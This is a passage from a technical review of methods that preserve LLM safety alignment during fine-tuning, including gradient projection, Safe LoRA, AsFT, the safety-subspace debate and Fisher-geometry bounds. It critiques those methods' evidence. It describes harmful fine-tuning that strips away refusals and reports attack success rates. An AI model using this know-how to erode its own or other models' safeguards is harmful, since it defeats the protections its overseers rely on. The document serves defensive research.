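Projecting out a single safety gradient preserves only the average safety across prompts. If two harmful prompts have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), so the projection allows a step along (0, 1) even though it makes the model less safe on one prompt and safer on the other. A designer can protect several directions instead, but this is practical only if safety depends on a small number of them.

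Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while task gradients spread over many more directions, and that the two subspaces often conflict. They also report that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), estimates the safety subspace and removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with it.

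The second claim and the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found on harmless data can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The cosine sums over every weight in the model, so millions of unrelated components can hide a conflict in a few important directions.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same first author, examined the gradient for a harmful question paired with a refusal. It used singular value decomposition to split the gradient matrix for each weight matrix into components. The 20 largest components accounted for 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2-7B and 92% to 95% in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

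Some of this concentration follows from how gradients are computed. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes a rank-one matrix, δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for a 40-token exchange therefore has rank at most 40, whatever the topic. Showing that safety gradients are unusually concentrated would require comparing them with gradients from harmless exchanges of the same length.

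The evidence for the one-example estimate has a similar problem. Three general refusals each produced output directions that overlapped with those of a larger safety set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. But the definition of overlap does not fix k, the number of directions kept from the larger set. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, random directions would overlap with those k directions by about k/4,096. An overlap of 0.9 is therefore far above chance if k is 20, but about what random directions would produce if k is 3,700.

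A test of behaviour gives stronger support. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which 95.2% of attacks succeeded. They then trained it for ten passes on a single refusal. Either of two general refusals reduced the attack success rate to zero, while refusals about specific subjects left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware). One example can restore refusals across many subjects, but the choice of example matters. The tests of usefulness covered three tasks, general knowledge and conversation, but not whether the repaired model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

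SPF has a proof that it converges on the task and keeps safety drift within a bound. Such a bound has to limit two sources of error. The first is the part of the safety gradient outside the protected subspace. If the protected directions hold 92% of the gradient's squared length, the remainder has √0.08, or about 28%, of its length, so in the worst case an update could raise the safety loss at 28% of the rate possible without protection. The second is the curvature of the safety loss. If the curvature is at most ℓ in any direction, it can add up to ½ℓ‖Δθ‖² to the loss in one step. A proof can therefore be correct and still allow substantial harm if ℓ is large or the increases accumulate over many steps.

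Zhang and colleagues report that SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even with adversarial data or long fine-tuning. They also report that it resists jailbreaks that change during an attack.

Removing a whole safety subspace has the same drawback as OGD, because it discards helpful movement too. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, keep the helpful part. They estimate the gradient of a safety score, which rises as the model gets safer, and split it into its leading pieces. If the task update has coefficient c along one of these pieces, ASCENT keeps c when it is positive and otherwise shrinks it to

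c / (1 + λw²)

where w measures the importance of the piece and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the two-weight SafeGrad example, λ = w = 1 halves the harmful component. The gradient (3, −1) becomes (2, 0), and the step raises the safety loss by 2η instead of 4η. As λ grows, the result approaches SafeGrad's (1, 1).

Qi and colleagues prove that this selective shrinking best balances closeness to the original task update against first-order harm. It guarantees only that, according to the gradient estimate, the new update is no worse for safety than the old one along the protected directions. ASCENT therefore also takes separate steps that raise the safety score. Those steps alone lowered the attack success rate by an average of 13.4 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but they made the models worse at their tasks. Adding the selective shrinking increased the reduction to 20.2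 points and restored task performance.

Some methods do the reverse and protect general abilities from safety training, which can make a model worse at other things, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents NSPO, which confines safety updates to a null space chosen to spare general abilities. A related method, OGPSA, computes gradients on a small set of general-capability data, finds the few directions that describe them best and removes those directions from each safety gradient. It must recompute these reference gradients from time to time. The mathematics is the same as for a safety constraint, with the two losses swapped.

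### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA lets fine-tuning run without a constraint and projects the result. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start with a chat model and the base model it came from, and subtract one from the other at each layer to get a matrix V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. This needs no safety data and no further training. From V they form

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and, where a layer's LoRA update ΔW seems to point away from the alignment direction, they replace it with ĈΔW. To decide which layers to change, they compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and ĈΔW. For a true projector, this equals the share of the update's length that survives projection. A layer whose cosine falls below a chosen threshold gets the projected update, and the others keep theirs.

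The printed formula has a problem. Safe LoRA adapts two kinds of attention matrix, and in Llama-2-7B both have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. For a square V, the inverse of VᵀV exists only if V itself has an inverse, and then

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

If V is invertible, the projection is the identity matrix and changes nothing, and if V has no inverse, the formula is undefined. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version gave a model trained on harmful examples a harmfulness score of 1.18 on GPT-4's scale from 1 (safest) to 5, compared with 4.66 for ordinary LoRA. Multiplying by the identity matrix could not have lowered the score, so the code presumably computed something else. It may have used a pseudo-inverse that ignores very small directions, or the result may reflect numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix.

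Their main results on harmful data use a cheaper matrix, which takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If V has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, C multiplies the matching components of the update by σᵢ²/‖V‖. This favours the output directions that safety training changed most, but it also changes the size of the update. C isn't a projector, since applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. For a square V, the average of the factors σᵢ²/‖V‖ equals the root-mean-square of V's entries. If this is 0.001, C almost erases the update except along a few strong directions.

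Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by undoing fine-tuning in the layers it changes. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this explanation. On the same scale, the original model scored 1.058:

| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 of 10 | 6.34 of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.66% | 49.79% |
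| Dialogue summaries only | 1.27 | 1.061 | 49.57% | 50.96% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 of 10 | 5.62 of 10 |

The scores out of 10 come from MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and the percentages measure word overlap with reference summaries. In the first row, Safe LoRA changed every adapted layer and almost exactly restored the original model, which scored 6.31 on MT-Bench. This was the best possible outcome because the fine-tuning data contained nothing the model was meant to learn, so the row is weak evidence about whether the alignment direction separates safety from useful learning.

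The dialogue summaries are a harder test because the original model scored only 34% on the task, which left room to learn. Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of that learning while changing seven updates, about 11% of the total. When the model was fine-tuned on harmless summaries, Safe LoRA brought harmfulness almost back to its original level without reducing accuracy, which is useful evidence that it can counter ordinary drift. Deleting those seven updates completely and comparing the results would be more informative. If the model stayed just as safe and just as good at summarising, choosing the right layers would matter more than V.

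Llama-3-8B-Instruct benefited less. Safe LoRA changed about 35% of its layers. On harmless summaries, harmfulness fell only from 1.16 to 1.15, while the summary score fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the base model with a chat model that they had made unsafe by harmful fine-tuning. The resulting V describes a quite different weight change, but the defence worked about equally well. This is another hint that the exact contents of V may matter little.

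### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, object that projecting a finished update layer by layer can break up features that the layers learned together. They apply the restriction during training instead, through a penalty. Writing C_aligned for the projector onto the alignment direction, they split the update into two parts:

ΔW = C_alignedΔW + (I − C_aligned)ΔW

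and add the size of the second part to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C_aligned)ΔW‖²

The penalty depends on how far sideways the weights end up from their starting point, so many small steps incur the same penalty as one large step that ends in the same place. The weights can still move sideways if this lowers the task loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. AsFT used λ = 1, and values between 0.1 and 10 gave similar results. Above 10, task accuracy fell.

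When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score averaged 35.5% over four tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task performance was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively. After fine-tuning on clean news-topic data, the harmful score was 2.4% for both ordinary fine-tuning and Safe LoRA and 1.6% for AsFT, so neither defence had much drift to prevent.

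The justification for the penalty is a picture of the safety landscape. Earlier work by Peng and colleagues had found a safety basin, a region around a chat model in which random weight changes leave its safety intact. Yang and colleagues looked at two particular directions, the alignment direction and the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. They measured how far the model could move along each before its safety failed:

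| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful fine-tuning direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The models' weights could move between 13 and 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful direction before safety was lost. Yang and colleagues call this region of safe weights a narrow safety basin. Because the harmful direction was nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, they concluded that orthogonal movement is the main source of lost safety, and designed AsFT to suppress all of it.

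### Along a safety direction or away from it?

The alignment direction is the change in weights that took the model from its unsafe version to its safe one. SafeGrad, SPF and GuardSpace (Zhang and colleagues) instead try to avoid changes that would alter the current model's answers to harmful prompts. The directions they avoid can differ from the alignment direction, because moving along a direction that improved safety a great deal early in training may have almost no effect on safety by the end.

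Suppose the safety loss is S = e⁻ˣ + 5y², and safety training moved the model from (0, 0) to (3, 0), lowering S from 1 to 0.05. The alignment direction is therefore (1, 0). From (3, 0), moving 0.5 forward along x lowers S to 0.03, and moving 0.5 back raises it to 0.08. Moving 0.5 along y raises S to 1.30, so y is the sensitive direction. Here, keeping the update along the alignment direction and keeping it away from the sensitive direction both restrict it to x.

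The methods can still disagree. At (3, 0), the bottom of the valley, the slope in y is zero, so the gradient of S is (−0.05, 0) and lies along the alignment direction. A fixed projector that removed this gradient's direction would block x and leave y free, the opposite of AsFT's rule. If the model then moved to y = 0.1, the slope in y would be 1, and a newly computed gradient would show that y is a sensitive direction. So the difference between the two objects resolves the contradiction only if the gradient methods find the sensitive directions, which they may miss at the start of training.

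AsFT's penalty also ignores the sign of an update along the alignment direction. Subtracting V from the chat model's weights gives back the unsafe model, so an update of −V would undo all of the safety training. But −V lies entirely along the alignment direction, so AsFT's penalty on it is zero, and a true projector onto that direction would leave it unchanged. GEM, SafeGrad and ASCENT check the sign of a change, so they avoid this problem when their gradients are accurate. The problem may seldom matter in practice. AsFT measured an average cosine of 0.0006 between the directions of harmful fine-tuning and safety training, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse safety training.

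That small cosine isn't evidence that orthogonal changes are generally dangerous, because random changes are also almost entirely orthogonal and do little damage within the ordinary safety basin. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Yang and colleagues' random directions had a cosine of 0.0085 with the alignment direction, so the angle was 89.5 degrees, compared with 89.96 degrees for the harmful direction. Nikkumbh and colleagues' random weight changes also had almost no effect on safety. The harmful direction was dangerous because training on harmful answers had produced it, not because it was orthogonal to V.

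The path-and-damage distinction thus explains only one part of AsFT's finding, the long, safe stretch along the alignment direction. It gives no reason to expect damage from every sideways move, and the random changes show that most such moves are harmless.

AsFT's penalty could still work for a simpler reason. If the alignment direction is one long vector, everything except a single direction counts as sideways movement, and the penalty falls on almost the whole update. It then acts much like an ordinary penalty on the size of ΔW, which would weaken a harmful update whatever direction it exempted. (If V is instead a square, invertible matrix, as in Safe LoRA's formula, C_aligned is the identity and the penalty disappears, which the results rule out.)

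An ablation in the paper fits this explanation. Penalising movement orthogonal to the alignment direction lowered the harmful score, while penalising movement along it did not. But the first penalty covers nearly all of the update and the second almost none, so the result would probably be the same if V were a random direction. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on update size, at equal task accuracy, would show whether the alignment direction contributes anything.

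Yang and colleagues also tested a version of AsFT for models whose base weights are unavailable. Like the gradient methods, it uses harmful data to find harmful directions and guides fine-tuning away from them. On news topics with 10% harmful data, the harmful score averaged over five training-set sizes was 14.8% without a defence, 9.0% with this version and 3.2% with the original AsFT. Avoiding known harmful directions helped less than restricting nearly all directions, perhaps because the harmful examples covered only some of the directions in which the model could become unsafe.

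## Can safety be separated from ordinary learning by a subspace?

A subspace constraint interferes little with learning a new task if the task needs different directions from those that support refusals. If the directions are the same, the constraint must either let safety drift or stop the model from learning. Two studies from 2024 suggested that safety occupies a small, partly separate region of the weights. A later test on five models found that the main directions of safety training contribute to useful and harmful learning alike. That result is strong evidence against defences built on the alignment direction, such as Safe LoRA. It is weaker evidence against a projector built from a layer's inputs, which can protect refusals without this separation but may reduce task accuracy.

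### The case for separation in 2024

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but for little else. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of a loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They computed one set of scores on harmful requests paired with refusals and another on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the total, made nearly every attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeed. Average accuracy on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

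Wei and colleagues found a separate safety region only after discarding the shared weights. When they deleted the most important of 4,096 directions for refusals without removing the shared part first, accuracy fell to 38%, so the strongest safety directions were also general-purpose.

That remainder depends on the prompts used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten sets of harmful prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 29% to 42% of the weights that appeared in at least one selection appeared in all ten, depending on the cut-off. This fell to 17% to 24% after they discarded the weights important for ordinary instructions. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The search therefore finds something real, but not one fixed region.

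Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights that mattered most for safety did little to preserve it. After fine-tuning on 50 Alpaca examples, 91% of harmful requests succeeded, both with no weights frozen and with the most safety-critical 48% frozen. Freezing 67% lowered the figure only to 85%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. This is easy because each of a layer's outputs is a sum over many weights, and the unfrozen ones can change that sum no matter how many others are frozen. A null-space projector restricts the sum itself, so the failure of freezing is not evidence against it.

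Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They worked mostly with a small transformer and an artificial language, in which each input paired an operation with some text to represent requests such as designing a bicycle or a bomb. The model learned to give an empty answer to the unsafe pairs. The resulting weight change strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones. It also pushed the layer's outputs for unsafe inputs into directions that the weight matrix almost never produced before safety training, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

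Those output directions are the null space of the old matrix's transpose. GuardSpace uses a different null space, made of input directions that harmful prompts don't use. Jain and colleagues' result supports subspace defences more generally, because it shows that safety training can produce a change that acts almost only on unsafe inputs. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed similar clusters, but that comparison was between base and chat models, which differ in much more than safety. The change also failed to act on successful jailbreaks, because their activations resembled those of safe inputs.

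### Keeping or removing the safety directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate safety subspace in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B). Their paper, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

They built candidate subspaces from two weight differences. The first was the chat model's weights minus its base model's, as in Safe LoRA. The second was meant to isolate safety from general helpfulness. To get it, they fine-tuned the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, then subtracted the base weights. For each matrix, a singular value decomposition ranked the directions of change by size, and the leading ones became the columns of U. The projector P = UUᵀ splits any later fine-tuning update Δ into PΔ, which lies inside the subspace, and (I − P)Δ, which lies outside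 it. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular directions of the same difference and directions taken from a random matrix.

The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in a subspace:

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

If the squared entries of Δ add up to 25 and those of PΔ add up to 9, P keeps 36% of the energy. A random subspace with half of the available dimensions keeps about half.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The harmful update did not have a larger share of its energy in the candidate subspace than the maths update did, though it should have if the subspace were about safety. For both updates, the energy kept rose linearly with the size of the subspace, just as it did for random directions.

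Projections with equal energy could still have different effects on the model. In a parallel projection, the researchers kept only PΔ and added it to the chat model. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness as GPT-4o-mini's average rating of answers to harmful prompts, from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness of 1.74 and an accuracy of 20%. With the whole update, these rose to 3.41 and 30%. With half of the directions kept, harmfulness was 2.61 using the leading directions and 2.15 using random ones, while accuracy was 26% and 25%.

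Dividing each change by the change from the full update makes the five models comparable:

| Model, half of the directions kept | Accuracy gain kept, leading | Accuracy gain kept, random | Harmfulness rise kept, leading | Harmfulness rise kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
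| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The leading directions strengthen both kinds of learning in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, and that they amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. "Equally" is a slight overstatement, because in four of the five models the advantage over random directions is clearly larger for harmfulness than for accuracy. This suggests a partial link with safety, but the evidence is weak, since a change of one percentage point in accuracy moves some of these shares by 14 points.

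In the next experiment, the researchers tried to remove harmful learning from an update trained on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. They used an orthogonal projection, keeping only (I − P)Δ. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. On this evidence, removing random directions is the better of the two ways to reduce harmfulness, because it preserves more accuracy.

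The scores that Ponkshe and colleagues tabulate for the mixed data are labelled parallel projection, and they approach those of the fully fine-tuned model as the subspace grows. They therefore probably describe keeping the leading directions rather than removing them, but accuracy and harmfulness still rise together. For Llama-2-7B, the whole update gave 30% accuracy and a harmfulness of 3.08. Keeping half of the directions gave 25% and 2.15, whether they were the leading directions or random ones. Keeping 1% gave 21% and 1.77, close to the model's scores before fine-tuning. Making the update smaller would produce much the same pattern.

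Several checks support the result. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed in the two Qwen models examined, so the projections had not simply broken the models. Refusals of harmless questions stayed rare. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from maths in any of the ten layers tested, and a different method of safety training gave the same pattern.

The attempt to isolate safety was less successful. Llama-2-7B trained only on safe answers still had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the chat model. Because this training made the model only slightly safer, the resulting weight difference is poor evidence about whether a safety subspace exists, and the chat-minus-base results are more informative.

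### Comparing subspaces directly

Even if the leading directions of safety training are not specific to safety, some other set might be. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For each update they kept just enough leading directions to account for a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions kept from two updates, and there are k₁ and k₂ of them, the mode subspace overlap is

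‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. The floor and a wall of a room share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 1/2. This is less than the average of 2/3 for two randomly tilted planes in three-dimensional space. An overlap is therefore meaningful only when compared with the chance level, which is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space.

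All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model, although Ponkshe and colleagues had expected them to be, because one adds safety and the other removes it. In the main comparison, the updates from useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. When the researchers used the models trained only on safe answers, the maths and safety updates overlapped most.

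A shared starting point may explain some of this. Useful and harmful fine-tuning both start from the chat model, while alignment starts from the base model, and gradients computed at the same weights tend to share features. But the maths and safety updates in the other comparison started from different weights, so this explanation does not cover them.

The measure also ranks directions by how far the weights moved, not by how much the movement affected refusals. Suppose each subspace has 500 dimensions and only five of them control refusals. Those five can change the overlap by at most one percentage point, so a small, separate safety subspace could exist and barely affect the result. SPF's finding that safety gradients have low rank is consistent with such a subspace but doesn't establish that one exists, because ordinary tasks may need the same few directions.

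### What the activations add

The fourth experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded the activations at the last generated token and computed the same overlap. The overlap again exceeded chance for every pair. The two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, although they should have if harmful prompts had their own subspace.

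Two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart, so this result doesn't contradict the clusters that Jain and colleagues found, or the linear classifier with which Cao and colleagues told harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. If all the harmful prompts sit at +1 on a line and all the harmless ones at −1, both groups span the same line, so their subspace overlap is 1, yet a cut at zero separates them completely. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace that belongs to safety alone, but they overstate this result when they conclude that safety "is not linearly separable".

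Their claim is the relevant one for a projector, though. A classifier can distinguish +1 from −1 along a direction, but a linear weight update that has no effect on an input x has no effect on −x either. If maths problems used only the input directions that harmful prompts use, the condition ΔW·X = 0 would leave the layer's response to both unchanged, and the adapter could not learn maths. With a null-space projector, entanglement can therefore prevent learning, but it does not weaken the protection of refusals.

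How serious the threat is depends on how much maths-related activation lies in the directions that harmful prompts use least, since the projector leaves those directions to the adapter. The experiment measured only the overlap between the directions that each group of prompts uses most. The two groups could share their strongest directions, perhaps because all text uses them, while plenty of maths-related activation remains in the directions left to the adapter.

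### How far the objection reaches

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that projection defences are "unlikely to suppress harmfulness without incurring comparable losses in utility". Their weight experiments support this fairly directly for Safe LoRA, because they project finished updates much as Safe LoRA does. The support is less direct for AsFT, which acts during training. The paper also says SaLoRA relies on a separate safety subspace, but none of the weight experiments tested a constraint built from a layer's outputs, as SaLoRA's is.

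The effect of a projection also depends on when it is applied. Suppose a task loss is (x + y − 1)², training starts at (0, 0), and preserving safety requires y to stay fixed. Unconstrained training goes to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. Projecting that finished update gives (0.5, 0), where the loss is 0.25. If the projection is applied throughout training, the optimiser moves only along x and reaches (1, 0), where the loss is zero. Projecting afterwards removes part of a solution without letting the optimiser compensate. The weight experiments may therefore overstate how much accuracy would be lost under a constraint like GuardSpace's.

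Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions in a particular model's activations that strongly control refusal, but they deny that these directions form a stable subspace reserved for safety. GuardSpace's guarantee doesn't require such a subspace, because the algebra holds for any recorded inputs, regardless of what else the model uses the directions of those inputs for.

The finding that the same directions serve both kinds of learning also favours methods such as Qi and colleagues' ASCENT, which suppresses only the harmful part of an update.

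In an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues measure the entanglement in layer inputs. They record a layer's inputs, X, on harmful prompts and refusals, and use the eigenvectors of XXᵀ as new coordinates for the layer's weights. Each number in these coordinates is a combination of the original weights that responds to one input direction. Their method, WSR-Tune, freezes the 10% of these numbers to which a safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest.

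Kim and colleagues then measured how much activation energy the frozen part covered on held-out examples. It covered 53% for harmful prompts with safe answers and 36% for GSM8K problems, while freezing 10% of the original weights covered 32% and 29%. The new coordinates make the protection more specific to safety, but it still covers more than a third of the maths activation energy, and Kim and colleagues say that the separation is incomplete. The separation was clearest in one of the feed-forward matrices. Wei and colleagues had also found less overlap between safety and general ability in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

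The evidence that this partial separation protects refusals is less clear. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on GSM8K, an average of 20.8% of attacks succeeded, counting any answer that did not open with a standard refusal phrase as a success. Freezing original weights lowered this to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune lowered it to 6.9%. But freezing only 1% of the new coordinates gave 6.8%, and freezing 30% gave 8.1%. Perhaps very few coordinates matter, or perhaps the change of coordinates provides most of the protection without any freezing, since the optimiser AdamW takes different steps when the same weights are written differently. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these explanations, but neither the ablation nor the test of freezing levels includes that run.

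### Does a low task cost answer the objection?

GuardSpace kept harmful scores low with no loss of average task accuracy. This may show that safety need not reduce usefulness, or only that the tasks were easy enough to learn in whatever directions remained. Kim and colleagues ran several defences on tasks of different difficulty, which helps to judge between these explanations. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the average attack success rate. The first two columns use Llama-2-7B-Chat and the last uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH is a set of competition problems, and WSR-LoRA is the LoRA version of WSR-Tune.

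| Method | AGNEWS (news topics) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 92.8% / 7.5% | 36.2% / 25.9% | 25.3% / 5.8% |
| AsFT | 91.5% / 4.1% | 19.7% / 5.3% | 5.7% / 3.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 83.2% / 5.7% | 31.1% / 8.3% | 22.0% / 3.9% |
| SaLoRA | 92.7% / 9.7% | 38.7% / 30.8% | 23.2% / 6.6% |
| WSR-LoRA | 93.3% / 8.0% | 33.5% / 7.4% | 24.0% / 4.2% |

Testing AsFT only on an easy task can hide how much accuracy it loses. It lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on news topics but by 16.5 points on GSM8K, with the same model and penalty strength. On MATH, it loses more than three-quarters of LoRA's accuracy. Yang and colleagues' own tests had found no average loss. A weaker penalty might reduce the loss, but a good result on news topics would not have shown the need to try one.

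Difficulty doesn't fully explain the accuracy losses, because Safe LoRA shows the opposite pattern and loses most on news topics. SaLoRA loses little accuracy on any task, but it also fails to reduce successful attacks below LoRA's level, so its accuracy isn't evidence of whether safety and learning can be separated. The most encouraging result is WSR-LoRA's on GSM8K, where it cuts the rate of successful attacks from 25.9% to 7.4% and loses 2.7 points of accuracy. This is a much better tradeoff than Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, but WSR-LoRA doesn't reduce successful attacks at all on news topics.

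This comparison doesn't include GuardSpace, whose results are a counterexample to the prediction of comparable losses. Those results don't show that safety and maths use different directions, though, because Zhang and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples. A model with billions of weights can fit so few examples in many different ways, some of which will avoid almost any forbidden subspace. A task that demands much more learning would leave fewer ways to fit the data within the constraint, and AsFT's results on GSM8K and MATH are a reason to expect a larger loss on such a task.

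## What does "flat geometry" mean, and what would it guarantee?

Many defences that project weight updates rely on an estimate of how much a change in each direction harms safety. The flat-geometry assumption is that one quadratic formula, measured before fine-tuning, gives the harm from any weight change. If it held, a random update would almost never weaken refusals, and neither would an update that avoided a limited set of known directions.

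In a flat geometry, the difference between two models' answers depends only on the difference between their weights, just as the distance between two points on a flat sheet depends only on the difference between their coordinates. "Flat" does not describe the loss surface here, which is bowl-shaped.

### From KL divergence to a quadratic

Let p₀(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and p(y|x) the changed model's. The safety loss is the KL divergence between them, averaged over a set of safety prompts:

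S(Δθ) = average over x of Σ_y p₀(y|x) log [p₀(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start instead from the drop in the log-probability of ideal answers. They get the same formula by assuming that the original model gives every ideal answer exactly its ideal probability, an assumption they weaken in an appendix. Defining the loss as a KL divergence avoids the assumption, but then any change in the answers counts as harm, even one that makes the model refuse more.

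A Taylor expansion approximates S near Δθ = 0. The constant term and the slope are both zero, as they were for SafeGrad's KL loss, because the two models start out identical.

The next term depends on the second derivatives of −log p, averaged over the model's own answers. Writing g for ∇log p(y|x), these second derivatives are ggᵀ − ∇²p/p. The average of ∇²p/p is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves the Fisher matrix:

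F = average of ggᵀ, over prompts x and answers y drawn from the original model

For small changes, then,

S(Δθ) ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

with an error that shrinks like the cube of the update's length. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives the same quadratic.

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the answers are to movement along its direction. If an update moves a distance aⱼ along eigenvector j, then

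S ≈ ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.00005 along the second. Springer and colleagues define the sensitivity subspace as the span of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An update with no component in that subspace raises the loss by at most ½λ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue outside it. This worst-case bound is the guarantee that flat geometry would give a projector.

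### Four separate assumptions

The guarantee is useful only if all of the following hold:

- F has few large eigenvalues. Otherwise the projector must either leave sensitive directions open or block so many that the model can't learn.
- F stays fixed as the weights change. Otherwise a direction that was harmless at the start may become sensitive later.
- The higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion are negligible over the whole distance that fine-tuning covers.
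- The prompts used to estimate F represent all of the safety behaviour that matters. A refusal that none of them tests can disappear without raising S.

A model with one weight shows how the formula can fail. Suppose it refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that F = p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, F is only 0.0099. Lowering θ by 4.6 brings the refusal rate down to 50%. The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.10 for that move, but the true value is 0.64, because F grows 25-fold, to 0.25, as θ falls. A model that refuses with near certainty looks insensitive to changes in θ at its starting point, and the formula wrongly assumes that it stays that way throughout the move.

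Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate in language model pretraining. They trained a model with 150 million weights, saved it at every tenth of the run, and continued training each saved copy on the approximation. At a batch size of 64, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run when they started at or before the 60% mark, and for 8.4% of the run when they started at the 90% mark.

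Meterez and colleagues also tried replacing the network with a linear approximation while keeping the exact formula for the loss. From the 70% mark, this approximation stayed accurate for 3.5% of the run, against 1.9% for the full quadratic. Some of the quadratic's error therefore comes from how probabilities respond to the network's outputs, as in the one-weight example. Fine-tuning starts from a fully trained model, which is encouraging for the quadratic. But they approximated the loss that the model was training on, and a safety loss on other prompts could behave differently.

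### Why a random update would be safe

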